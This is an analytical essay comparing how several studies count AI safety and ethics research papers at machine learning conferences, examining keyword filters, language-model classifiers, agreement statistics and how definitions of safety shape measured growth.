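The arXiv series gives rough evidence of a steep rise after 2022. Its author published it without peer review, rates the noise in each topic query only as low, medium or high, and advises readers to rely more on the shape of the curves than on exact numbers. The website for *How much of ML research is about AI safety* now includes an experimental arXiv trend line, but the post gives no figures for it and leaves a full analysis of preprints to future work.

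### What happened when researchers tested a keyword list

Roytburg and Miller used keywords to find safety and ethics work among 102,329 conference papers. They drew the keywords from surveys of the two fields, asked two graduate researchers to review the lists, and checked the keywords against papers with known labels.

The test set contained 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated NeurIPS papers. The safety keywords matched 68 of the safety papers (90.7%), and the ethics keywords matched 60 of the ethics papers (80%). True recall is probably lower, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. A paper with unusual vocabulary is less likely to match a keyword and perhaps also less likely to appear in a survey.

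Roytburg and Miller also report false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. A false-positive rate is the fraction of papers on other subjects that match the keywords. At these rates, the safety keywords alone would have matched about 40,000 papers in the collection. The two lists together matched only 11,831, or about 12% of the collection.

The two lists together matched 12.8% of all NeurIPS papers, so a random 75 should have produced about 10 matches. But if the rates refer to the 75 unrelated papers, which is one possible explanation, the safety list matched 31 of them and the ethics list 42.

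The rates could instead refer to all 150 papers outside each category, so that ethics papers count as "other" in the safety test and safety papers count as "other" in the ethics test. There would then be 62 false matches for safety and 84 for ethics. If about 10 of the false matches in each test were unrelated papers, then about 52 of the 75 ethics papers matched a safety keyword, and about 74 of the 75 safety papers matched an ethics keyword. The ethics list would then have matched more safety papers than ethics papers, which is hard to believe, especially as only 9.5% of the papers in the final collection match both lists.

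Neither explanation fits, so the test probably used a looser search than the one used to filter the collection. The results by venue also suggest the search was not uniform. The language model then kept the matching papers whose main contribution was to AI safety or ethics.

| Venue | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the model | Share of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 (5.8%) | 602 | 98% |
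| ICML | 7,979 | 449 (5.6%) | 406 | 90% |
| AAAI (general AI) | 14,137 | 1,022 (7.2%) | 779 | 76% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 (12.8%) | 1,038 | 53% |
| Language-processing conferences | 52,604 | 6,174 (11.7%) | 2,156 | 35% |
| Three ethics and security conferences | 1,603 | 1,518 (94.7%) | 1,461 | 96% |

(The matches by venue add up to 11,746, slightly below the total of 11,831 that Roytburg and Miller give.)

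The match rate at NeurIPS was more than twice that at ICLR or ICML, and the model rejected 47% of the NeurIPS matches but only 2% of those from ICLR. The three conferences publish similar research, so a single keyword list applied in the same way should not give such different results. Roytburg and Miller may have changed the keywords or the matching rules between venues.

Treating the language model's decisions as correct gives an estimate of the keyword filter's error rate in actual use. The model kept 6,442 of the keyword matches and rejected 5,389. The rejected papers are about 5.6% of all the papers on other subjects, far below the rates in the test. Almost half of the keyword matches were still wrong, because papers on other subjects far outnumber those on safety and ethics.

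Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions and mostly agreed with them, one on 109 papers and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but that number is their raw agreement (111 of 120 papers). Kappa would be about 0.85 if each annotator had accepted half the papers, which is still high. These figures don't measure how many safety papers the keywords missed, because the model was never given papers that matched neither list.

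Roytburg and Miller also used keywords to divide the final collection. They classed the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and another 609 as mixed. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions a validation experiment could count as mixed, or as safety if it uses none of the ethics phrases.

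The large differences between venues can distort measurements of growth. Language-processing conferences supplied just over half of the keyword matches but only a third of the papers the model kept. If those conferences grew and the others did not, the keyword count would rise even if safety and ethics research kept the same share of papers at every venue. Some of that increase would be real growth in the research, but about two-thirds of the added matches would be papers on other subjects.

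## Language-model classification of conference papers

Roytburg and Miller's language model classified only papers that had already matched a keyword, so it could not recover safety papers that the keywords missed. Two other counts used a language model to classify every accepted paper from its title and abstract. One is the AI Safety Research Tracker, the project behind the LessWrong post on three large machine learning conferences, and the other is Silva's study of ten venues. In both, safety papers made up about 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, about 4% in 2024 and just over 6% in 2025.

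### How the two counts work

In this kind of study, researchers write a prompt that defines each class of paper, and a model applies the definitions to one abstract at a time. The prompt has to define safety because the model, unlike ETO's classifier, isn't trained on labelled examples of it. Silva calls the definitions the study's main design decision. The model processes whole sentences, so it can usually distinguish the alignment of two images from the alignment of an AI system with human values.

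The Tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash assigns each paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explainability, or general capabilities. It also rates how central safety is to each safety paper on a seven-point scale, but the yearly totals include all safety papers regardless of score.

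Silva classified the papers in two stages. First, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted all 69,290 papers into four similar classes. Silva tuned this screen for recall by instructing the model to choose safety or ethics whenever it was unsure. The screen kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them as safety and the rest as ethics. The second stage covered only papers that the screen had kept, so it could remove those kept by mistake but could not restore any dropped by mistake.

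In the second stage, a later version of the same model reread the kept papers, using a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked borderline cases. It scored how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper, with 1 for a side note, 2 for one goal among equals and 3 for the main goal. Dropping the papers that scored 1 left 2,182 of the 3,172 safety papers (69%). The model could record disagreement with the class a paper got in the screen but could not change it, so a safety paper wrongly put under ethics stayed there.

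### The yearly counts

| Year | Safety share, Tracker | Safety share, Silva | Safety count, Tracker | Safety count, Silva | All accepted, Tracker | All accepted, Silva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | | 9 | | 2,701 | |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 26 | 34 | 3,669 | 6,946 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | | 31 | | 4,674 | 8,302 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | | 48 | | 4,998 | 8,633 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 101 | 160 | 6,619 | 10,736 |
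| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 370 | 580 | 8,905 | 14,513 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% | 744 | 1,282 | 12,249 | 20,160 |
| 2026 (partial) | 8.3% | | 999 | | 11,979 | |

Silva shows 2021 and 2022 only in a chart, but subtracting the other four years from the six-year total leaves 126 safety papers for those two years together, or 0.7% of the papers accepted.

The Tracker's figures for 2026 include ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year. Those two conferences had more safety papers in 2026 than all three had in 2025. The share of papers that are about safety is a fairer comparison than the number of papers, since the three conferences have had similar shares. The 2026 share could still change when the NeurIPS papers are added.

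The growth multiple depends heavily on the years chosen.

| Period | Tracker, count | Tracker, share | Silva, count | Silva, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2026 | 111 | 25 | | |
| 2020–2025 | 29 | 8.6 | 38 | 13 |
| 2022–2025 | 15.5 | 6.3 | | |
| 2023–2025 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.3 |

From 2023 onwards the two studies nearly agree. Over 2020–2025, Silva's share grew 1.5 times as much as the Tracker's because it started lower, at 0.5% compared with 0.7%. Silva's additional venues may explain the lower start. If Silva's model had labelled as many safety papers at the three shared conferences as the Tracker's did, Silva's other seven venues would have gone from 8 safety papers in 2020 (0.2%) to 538 in 2025 (6.9%). Most of those papers would be at language-processing conferences, where a steep rise is plausible once chatbots became a main subject of research. But the studies found only 26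 and 34 safety papers in 2020, so labelling a handful differently would also change the growth multiples noticeably.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

In the Tracker's data, the number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. The conferences accepted 35% more papers in 2024, but that growth alone would have raised the count only to about 136. Silva's count rose from 160 to 580, while growth alone would have raised it to about 216. In both studies, safety papers' share of accepted papers rose 2.7-fold that year, which accounts for about half of the increase in the Tracker's share between 2022 and 2025.

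A change in the mix of venues can't explain the jump. Silva's corpus gained a conference in 2024 because NAACL, a language-processing conference, did not meet in 2023. But the Tracker covers the same three conferences in both years, and its share rose just as much.

The timing fits the expected delay between ChatGPT's release and any effect on conference proceedings. Keyword counts from arXiv and Scopus also grew fastest in 2024, although they rose only about two and a half times. ETO reports its big jump in 2023. ETO dates papers by their earliest version, which would explain part of the difference, but the arXiv search also uses submission dates and still shows faster growth in 2024.

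Part of the jump may reflect a change in which systems researchers attacked and tested, rather than an increase in safety work. Under Silva's rules, a paper on fooling a language model counts as safety research, but one on fooling a narrow image classifier counts as reliability research.

### How Silva tested the labels

Silva had a second model, Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, label samples of the papers using the same prompts. For the screen, Silva sampled 400 papers, 100 from each class, and weighted the results to match the whole corpus. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Gemma would have kept 12.5% of the corpus, compared with 12.1% for the DeepSeek model.

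That kappa measures agreement on safety and ethics papers together, because "keep" covers both. Two models could label every kept paper differently, one as safety and the other as ethics, and still have a perfect kappa. Agreement on all four classes is a better guide and was also high, at 95% with a kappa of 0.85.

In the second stage, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 because both mostly answered "yes" and would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

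Silva also reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79, which corresponds to chance agreement of about 29%. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to a dominant label. Neither statistic is the single correct one, because they measure slightly different things about the same 85% agreement.

The low kappa also suggests that Gemma accepted more papers than the DeepSeek model did. The DeepSeek model confirmed 77% of the papers it had screened in, and Gemma must have confirmed roughly 90% for chance agreement to reach 72%. Most of the disagreements were therefore probably papers that Gemma accepted and the DeepSeek model rejected, and a count using Gemma's labels would have been larger.

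One of the study's authors then reviewed every disagreement in the samples, making 131 judgements on 124 papers from their titles and abstracts. The author agreed with the DeepSeek model in 29 of 34 cases from the second stage, which supports the model's stricter standard, but in only 12 of 30 from the screen. In the other 18, the model had kept papers that it should have dropped, as expected of a screen tuned for recall.

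Only one person did the review, so it can't show whether someone else would have made the same choices, and it is unclear from the paper whether the reviewer could see the models' labels while deciding. The review also doesn't cover papers that both models got wrong. It found no wrongly dropped papers, but its sample included only 200 of the 60,916 papers that the screen dropped. If 1% of the dropped papers were about safety or ethics, the study would be missing about 600 papers, and there would still be a 13% chance that a sample of 200 contained none of them.

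#### The growth figure depends on the weakest label

Silva compares the share of papers that passed the screen with the share confirmed in the second stage. The confirmed share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower in every year. Silva concludes that the trend is not an artefact of the lenient screen, since both shares follow the same pattern over time.

A constant gap of 1.5 points would not affect the rise in percentage points, but it would affect the multiple. The screened share would have risen about fourfold, from about 2.0% in 2020 to 7.9% in 2025, while the confirmed share rose thirteenfold. The second stage would have removed about three-quarters of the safety papers that passed the screen in 2020, but only about a fifth of those from 2025.

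So the thirteenfold figure depends on how the model classified early papers in the stage where the two models agreed least. The test sample for that stage included 100 randomly chosen safety papers without a focus on race, and by the same estimate only about four of them would be from 2020. If abstracts in 2020 were less likely to state a safety motive, the model may have removed papers that it would have kept had they appeared in 2025.

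Even so, the confirmed series is probably more accurate. The reviewer found that the screen had let in papers on game theory, statistical bias and the security of narrow models. If a similar number of irrelevant papers is included each year, the growth rate looks lower than it is.

### How small labelling errors shrink growth

Suppose conferences accept 10,000 papers a year, and the true share that are about safety rises from 0.5% to 6%. A model correctly identifies 90% of the safety papers and wrongly classifies 0.5% of the others as safety papers.

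| | True safety papers | Found | Wrongly included | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Last year | 600 | 540 | 47 | 587 |

The true rise is twelvefold, but the measured rise is only about sixfold. The gap comes from the 50 papers the model wrongly counts in each year, which double the small first total and barely affect the last one. The papers it misses do not change the multiple, because it misses one in ten in both years. The model labels about 99% of all papers correctly in both years, so high overall accuracy does not guarantee an accurate growth figure.

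If both error rates were known and constant, one could recover the true share:

true share = (measured share − rate of wrong inclusion) ÷ (recall − rate of wrong inclusion)

Neither study reports how often it wrongly counted papers on other subjects as safety papers. The low early counts set an upper limit on this rate, since the wrongly included papers can't outnumber all the papers labelled as safety. If the rate was the same every year, it was at most 0.33% in the Tracker, which labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, and at most 0.49% in Silva's study. Even if Silva's final count wrongly included only 0.25% of papers on other subjects, the true share of safety papers would have risen about 25-fold from 2020 to 2025, instead of 13-fold.

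The rate of wrong inclusion may not have been constant, however. Papers on language models became much more common after 2022, and a model may be more likely to misclassify a paper about a chatbot as safety research than one about image compression. If the rate in the example rose from 0.1% to 2%, the measured total would go from 55 to 728, a thirteenfold rise, slightly more than the true one. The researchers would have to check a sample of papers from each year by hand to find out whether the errors overstate or understate the growth.

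### What the Tracker checked

The Tracker uses a prompt that was revised until its classifications seemed fair by its creators' own criteria. The prompt, code and data are public, and the Tracker's website shows the model's reasoning for each of the 2,328 safety papers. Anyone can look through these papers and report any that don't belong, but checking them won't reveal safety papers that the model missed.

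The Tracker's post gives no precision, recall, or rate of agreement with a human or a second model. It does report one failure, in scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Language models were poor at judging this relevance, and people's judgments were sometimes contradictory.

IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort papers by topic, and researchers then reviewed its categories and changed some of them. Reviewing 55,794 papers would be impractical, but a sample would be enough to estimate precision. If a reader checked 300 randomly chosen papers that the model had labeled as safety research and found 270 labeled correctly, the estimate would be 90%, give or take about 3.5 points. Measuring recall would take far more reading, because safety papers are so rare among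 the papers the model did not label as safety research.

### Whether the two studies confirm each other

The two counts have nearly the same result, but they are weaker evidence than two independent counts would be, because more than half of Silva's papers come from the three conferences that the Tracker covers. The totals for those conferences are identical in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and differ by one paper in 2024. Two complete lists of the same proceedings should match, so this is no sign that one study copied the other's data.

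The two studies use similar categories. Silva's full name for the safety class is "AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment", and the Tracker's is "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)". Both studies also have a class that combines truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, which is not an obvious grouping. The Tracker divides safety into 17 topics, all of which appear among Silva's 19, mostly under the same names.

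Silva does not cite the Tracker and attributes the topics to published research agendas, including one from the AI company Anthropic. Some of the Tracker's topic labels are also used by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers. It has tracks called "Strategy & Forecasting" and "Policy & Governance", according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and a mentor's profile, MATS's *Megan Kinniment*, carries the label "Dangerous Capability Evals". A common vocabulary could explain some of the overlap in topics, but it explains the matching classes less well. One rubric may derive from the other, or both from a third source. Silva's prompts are due for release once a venue accepts the paper, and could then be compared directly with the Tracker's.

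Both studies also used DeepSeek's Flash models, which may make similar errors. If these models tend to miss safety work written in older vocabulary, both studies would undercount the early years and exaggerate growth. Silva's test with Gemma reduces this concern for the screen, but not for the Tracker's single pass or for Silva's second stage, where Gemma and DeepSeek differed most.

The agreement shows that the result holds under some changes in procedure. Silva used a longer prompt, a second reading and more venues, and still got nearly the same shares from 2023 onwards. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the shared definition is a good one or that the models apply it correctly. The two studies also have not compared their labels paper by paper, so their similar totals may include different papers. They could make this comparison for the three conferences they share after Silva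 releases the labels.

### What conference counts miss

Both studies miss journal articles, as well as the preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts already mentioned. Silva also excludes some conference papers, including those in "Findings", a secondary volume for papers that language-processing conferences accept outside the main programme. Papers in the separate track for datasets and benchmarks are excluded too, though a new test of whether chatbots give dangerous answers might well appear there.

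Other projects have applied language models to this wider literature. *The Guardrail*, a website, uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to pick out safety research from each day's new arXiv papers. Its creator calls the volume of potentially relevant work on arXiv overwhelming. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of safety papers, and its author was still working on a way to add forum posts and blogs.

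The gap is wide for some of the risks people most associate with AI safety. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 20 papers on testing models for deception or scheming (pursuing hidden goals strategically). Silva's ten venues published only 14 papers on these topics in six years.

Counting only accepted papers does not distort measured growth if conferences accept the same fraction of safety work every year, but that fraction can change. Suppose researchers submit 100 safety papers in one year and 600 a few years later, while the acceptance rate for them rises from 15% to 30%. The conference count would rise twelvefold, from 15 papers to 180, although submissions rose only sixfold. Overall acceptance rates at the Tracker's three conferences stayed between 20% and 30%, but the Tracker has no separate rate for safety papers.

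From 2022 to 2025, the Tracker's count of conference papers rose 15.5-fold, while the keyword count of arXiv preprints rose 8.9-fold. Safety researchers who once posted only preprints may now be getting papers into the main conferences, which would make the conference figures overstate the field's growth. The keyword search may also pick up many irrelevant papers every year, which would lower its growth multiple, as the 50 wrong papers did in the example.

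## How definitions decide whether fairness, privacy and robustness papers count

A paper on an algorithm that makes a credit-scoring model treat men and women alike counts as safety research in ETO's study and as ethics research in Silva's. A paper on an attack that fools an image classifier also counts as safety research for ETO, but Silva files it under reliability and leaves that class out of the safety total. Neither study is mistaken, but the choice of definition greatly affects measured growth, because researchers were already writing many papers on fairness, privacy and robustness when papers on frontier risks were still rare.

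### Four sets of rules

To decide whether a paper counts as safety research, ETO's annotators ask whether it helps AI systems do what their makers intended without harmful side effects. Makers seldom state their intentions, so the annotators assume that nobody intends a system to do what a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring model that discriminates by race therefore does not work as intended, and fairness research on preventing such discrimination counts as safety research.

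The same rules exclude papers that argue over which conception of fairness is right, though they count papers that build a particular conception into a system. ETO also excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, studies of the AI safety field, and research agendas. Read literally, the exclusion of research agendas covers even "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". If a paper's relevance is unclear, annotators assume it doesn't qualify.

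Roytburg and Miller define safety and ethics by their intellectual traditions. They trace safety from philosophical arguments about existential risk to the five problems in "Concrete Problems", which include reward hacking (scoring well on a goal without doing what its designers wanted) and robustness to unfamiliar data. They say ethics deals with fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. Under these definitions, robustness papers count as safety and fairness papers count as ethics. Privacy papers are harder to classify, because Roytburg and Miller cite VaultGemma, a Google language model built to protect the privacy of its training data, as an example of AI security, which they describe as a field related to safety.

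In Silva's rules, a paper's class can depend on what kind of system it studies or whom it is for:

- Adversarial robustness is safety for language models and agents, and reliability for narrow vision models.
- Privacy-preserving training is ethics, but attacks that extract training data from language models are safety.
- Research on how models represent things or reason is safety, even if the model is a toy. Explanations written for the people a decision affects are ethics.
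- Social bias in language models is ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, for example by red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures).

The Tracker has almost the same four classes as Silva, and its creators acknowledge that the boundaries between safety and the neighbouring classes are fuzzy. The table applies each project's rules to six invented papers. The answers for the Tracker are inferences from its class names and topic totals.

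| Paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training (adding noise so that no single record shows in the model) | Usually excluded | Unclear | Ethics | Probably ethics |
| Algorithm that equalises error rates between groups | Safety | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics |
| Adversarial attack on an image classifier | Safety | Safety | Reliability | Reliability, perhaps safety |
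| Jailbreak of a chatbot | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Post-hoc explanation (scoring which inputs led to an output) | Safety | Mostly safety | Reliability or ethics | Reliability |
| Study of a language model's internal workings | Probably safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |

All four definitions count the jailbreak paper as safety, and probably the study of internal workings too. ETO counts five of the six papers and Silva counts two.

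Post-hoc explanation is hard to classify under Roytburg and Miller's definitions. Their description of ethics covers explanations for affected people and cites a survey of one post-hoc technique. But Silva matched their labelled papers and reports that they merge explainability with safety.

It is also unclear which papers on image attacks the Tracker counts as safety research. Adversarial robustness was its largest safety topic in 2020–2022, whereas interpretability and related work made up more than half of Silva's safety papers in 2020. If the Tracker included some papers on attacks against image classifiers in those years, that would help explain why its safety share starts at 0.7%, compared with 0.5% in Silva. Over all years, though, adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up about 25% of safety papers in both studies, so some of the difference may come from how the models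 classify papers by topic.

### Narrow and broad growth in the same papers

Silva's data allow a cleaner test of how much the definition matters than comparing two studies with different definitions. Such a comparison doesn't isolate the definition's effect, because the studies also differ in corpus, years and method. Silva's data include yearly totals for both ethics and safety, drawn from the same papers by the same procedure, so widening the definition to include ethics leaves everything else fixed.

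Silva also reports that the share of ethics papers on fairness stayed near 40% and the share on privacy near 22%. The two middle rows are estimates based on those proportions.

| Classes counted | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 | Multiple | Share, 2020 | Share, 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 34 | 1,282 | 38 | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13 |
| Safety and privacy | about 104 | about 1,550 | 15 | 1.5% | 7.7% | 5.1 |
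| Safety and fairness | about 161 | about 1,770 | 11 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 3.8 |
| Safety and all ethics | 352 | 2,495 | 7.1 | 5.1% | 12.4% | 2.4 |
| Ethics alone | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 1.3 |

Adding ethics to safety cuts the growth in papers from 38-fold to sevenfold, and the growth in share from 13-fold to 2.4-fold. The combined multiple is an average of the two separate multiples, weighted by the size of each class in 2020:

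(34 ÷ 352) × 37.7 + (318 ÷ 352) × 3.8 ≈ 7.1

Ethics made up 90% of the combined total in 2020, so its slower growth gets 90% of the weight in the combined growth rate. Any large, established subject would have a similar effect, whether or not it was related to safety. The choice of definition matters much less when growth is measured in percentage points. Safety alone rose by 5.9 points, and the two classes together rose by 7.3 because ethics also gained a little.

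Robustness can't be added in the same way, because the paper gives no yearly totals for the reliability class. Once Silva's labels are released, readers who prefer a broader definition can add the safety and reliability classes together. To take an invented figure, if reliability papers were a constant 5% of accepted papers, the combined share would have only slightly more than doubled, from 5.5% to 11.4%.

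#### A check against other counts

Roytburg and Miller's yearly totals, which combine safety and ethics, provide a rough check. They rose 3.7-fold, from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The total falls to 1,275 in 2025, but only because the collection lacks that year's NeurIPS and ICML papers. Silva's count of safety papers alone rose 17-fold from 2020 to 2024. Silva doesn't give the number of ethics papers in 2024, but reports that they made up 5% to 7% of accepted papers every year. Allowing for rounding, this means Silva's safety and ethics papers together rose between 3.5- and 4.7-fold.

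Two conference counts that seem far apart are close when both include ethics. The match is only rough evidence, because the venues differ and Roytburg and Miller's keyword filter appears to have worked unevenly across them.

The more familiar contrast is between Silva's 38-fold rise and ETO's fourfold rise from 2018 to 2023, a roughly ninefold gap. Widening the definition in Silva's data to safety plus ethics reduces that gap by a factor of five, leaving a factor of less than two. The remainder cannot be attributed to corpus and method alone, because the periods also differ by two years and safety plus ethics is a poor match for ETO's definition.

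Most of the 1,778 fairness and discrimination papers among Silva's 4,226 ethics papers would qualify under ETO's rules. Most of the 949 on privacy and the 313 on philosophical foundations would not, and ETO would also count robustness papers that appear in neither of Silva's two classes. The treatment of privacy matters more at NeurIPS and ICML, where privacy accounts for nearly half of the ethics papers, than at the specialist ethics conferences, which cover a wider spread of topics.

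### Rules that depend on the system studied

Under Silva's rule for adversarial robustness, a research group can enter the safety count without changing its methods. For example, a group might publish ten papers a year on finding small changes to an input that make a model fail. In 2020 all ten are about image classifiers, but by 2025 eight are about chatbots and only two are about image classifiers. Silva's count would rise from zero to eight, while ETO would count all ten papers in both years, as would Roytburg and Miller.

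The rule exists because someone who breaks a chatbot's safeguards may get instructions for causing serious harm, a kind of misuse the frontier definition covers. Fooling a program that sorts holiday photographs has no comparable consequence. But the rule sorts papers by type of system, not by the severity of the harm, so an attack that stops a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign still counts as reliability research.

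Silva groups robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together, and their combined share of safety papers rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025, or from roughly 6 papers to roughly 770. The group also includes training models to follow human preferences, so the rise may not come from robustness work alone.

A narrower group of papers puts an upper limit on how much the rule can explain. Silva found 549 papers on red-teaming and adversarial robustness over all six years. Even if all of them had appeared in 2025 and come from researchers who had switched from images to chatbots, removing them would still leave 733 safety papers that year, about 22 times the total for 2020. Such switches could have raised the multiple considerably, but they can't account for most of it.

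Framing can also affect how other kinds of papers are classified. A paper that measures how often a chatbot repeats racial stereotypes counts as ethics under Silva's rules, but it may count as safety if it presents the stereotypes as failures found by red-teaming and proposes a guardrail against them. Privacy research is split in a similar way. Extracting a person's medical record from a language model counts as safety, while training a model so that nobody can extract the record counts as ethics, so two halves of one project could end up in different totals.

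### Where two sets of labels disagree

Silva also compared the first-stage screening labels with Roytburg and Miller's, paper by paper. Silva matched titles within each venue and year, which linked 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that Roytburg and Miller had collected from the venues both studies cover.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Silva: ethics | Silva: safety | Silva: reliability | Silva: general machine learning |
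|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies define ethics research in largely the same way, but their definitions of safety differ widely. Only about 510 of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller count as safety research also pass Silva's screen as safety papers. The final overlap would be smaller, because Silva's second stage removed nearly a third of the safety papers that passed the screen.

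Silva attributes the difference to definitions. That is plainly right for the 31% of papers in the reliability class, because one study counts robustness and uncertainty as safety and the other doesn't. It is less convincing for the 32% that Silva labelled as general machine learning, the class for papers with no safety, ethics or reliability focus. Silva says these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and gives the example of conservative reinforcement learning, which keeps a system close to behaviour already present in its data. But if one study classes a paper as mainly about safety and the other finds no safety focus in it, either their definitions are very different or one of the models misclassified it. Somebody would have to read a sample of the 600 or so papers to find out which.

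The frontier definition is narrower in principle, but Silva's safety papers are not simply a subset of Roytburg and Miller's collection. Silva's screen labelled 3,172 papers as safety, and only about 680 of them match a paper in Roytburg and Miller's collection under any label. The missing NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025 probably account for about 680 more. Even if all 1,129 unmatched papers in the shared venues were also on Silva's safety list, several hundred would remain that Roytburg and Miller's keywords or language model left out.

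Agreement also varies by venue. Silva's screen kept 96.6% of Roytburg and Miller's papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, as ethics or safety, compared with 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. The disagreement over what counts is therefore mostly about papers at the large machine learning conferences, where most of the measured growth in safety research took place.

### Whether researchers divide along the same line

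If safety and ethics researchers formed separate communities, a count could follow that division instead of imposing one. Conferences do little to separate the two. Authors who submit to ICLR choose a primary subject area, and one option combines alignment, fairness, safety and privacy. A count of papers in that area would be closer to the combined series than to either class alone, and it would miss any safety paper submitted under a different area.

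Roytburg and Miller looked for the division in co-authorship. They linked researchers who had written papers together and kept the 4,564 who had at least two papers in the collection. Homophily, the fraction of links that join two people in the same camp, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher, and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher.

These numbers are weaker evidence of two communities than they look, because the same papers determine both the camps and the links between authors. Each paper has a score based on its safety and ethics keywords, and an author's score combines those of all the author's papers. Two people whose only papers are two they wrote together will have the same score, whatever the papers are about. Every joint paper pulls its authors towards the same camp, so some homophily is built into the method.

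Taken literally, the scoring rule means that a "pure safety" author and a "pure ethics" author can never have written a paper together. Every paper by the first must match safety keywords and no ethics keywords, and every paper by the second must do the reverse, so no paper could belong to both. Yet about 17% of the co-authorship links cross between the camps.

The network probably assigns authors with mixed records to one camp or the other, which would explain why the three homophily figures agree to the first decimal place with a network with only two camps. But under the paper's classification, 51% of the repeat authors are mixed. The paper describes the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which can't be correct if half of them work on both.

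If people chose co-authors without regard to subject, about 51% of links in a two-camp network with these proportions would fall within a camp. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors and found that the real homophily was well above the shuffled figures. But shuffling authors' labels also breaks the built-in connection between a joint paper and its authors' scores. A fairer test would shuffle the labels of papers and then recalculate each author's camp.

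Their other results suggest a milder separation. In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, which the paper presents as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration arises because a few people write with very many others, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

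Silva's data show a clearer difference in how the two kinds of research are done. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. About 1% of safety papers include a study of people, compared with 10% of ethics papers. The class definitions again account for part of the difference, since a paper about harm to a social group is more likely to be labelled ethics. The two kinds of research differ less in where they are published. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the same machine learning and language-processing conferences that publish nearly all the safety papers.

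### How wide the definition should be

ETO chose a broad definition because no authoritative one exists and its users have different ideas of what safety means. It warns that its numbers may not match the body of research that people with a more specific interest have in mind. A broad definition is sensible for a public reference tool, but someone who cares only about misaligned systems can't subtract the fairness papers from ETO's total. A count with separate classes lets readers add up whichever ones suit their question.

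*AI Safety for Everyone* argues for a broad definition of AI safety on other grounds. Its authors believe that tying safety to existential risk excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of catastrophe. They also see AI safety as a continuation of older engineering. For example, work on controlling a robot within fixed limits resembles control theory, and work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering.

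The review's evidence for this continuity is weaker than its argument. Its search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find many robustness papers. Those papers do concern real dangers, but the search results can't show that they belong to the same field as research on deceptive models, because using "robust" as a search term presupposes that they do.

Counts of money and people raise the same problem. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes a 2018 estimate by the researcher Seb Farquhar that put the total for AI safety at about $9 million. According to a footnote, the estimate excludes people who work on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than safety. The post's author argues that such figures are too low because they miss research from outside effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to reducing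 existential risk. On this view, a method that makes AI systems safer should count even if its inventor wasn't thinking about safety.

The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of papers on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally), took nearly the opposite approach. One of its compilers called papers by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" and would now leave such work out. The compiler thought the work would have happened even if nobody had been motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and was not objecting to its quality. Yet Silva traces the broad definition in Roytburg and Miller's study to a research agenda that Hendrycks co-wrote.

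Each of these tests suits a different question. A paper's motive doesn't matter for estimating how much useful knowledge exists, and a narrow count will give too low an estimate. Measuring whether academics responded to concern about advanced AI after 2022 requires excluding research that would have happened anyway. But a motive test is hard to apply reliably, because abstracts often don't state a motive, and authors may add or drop one to suit reviewers.

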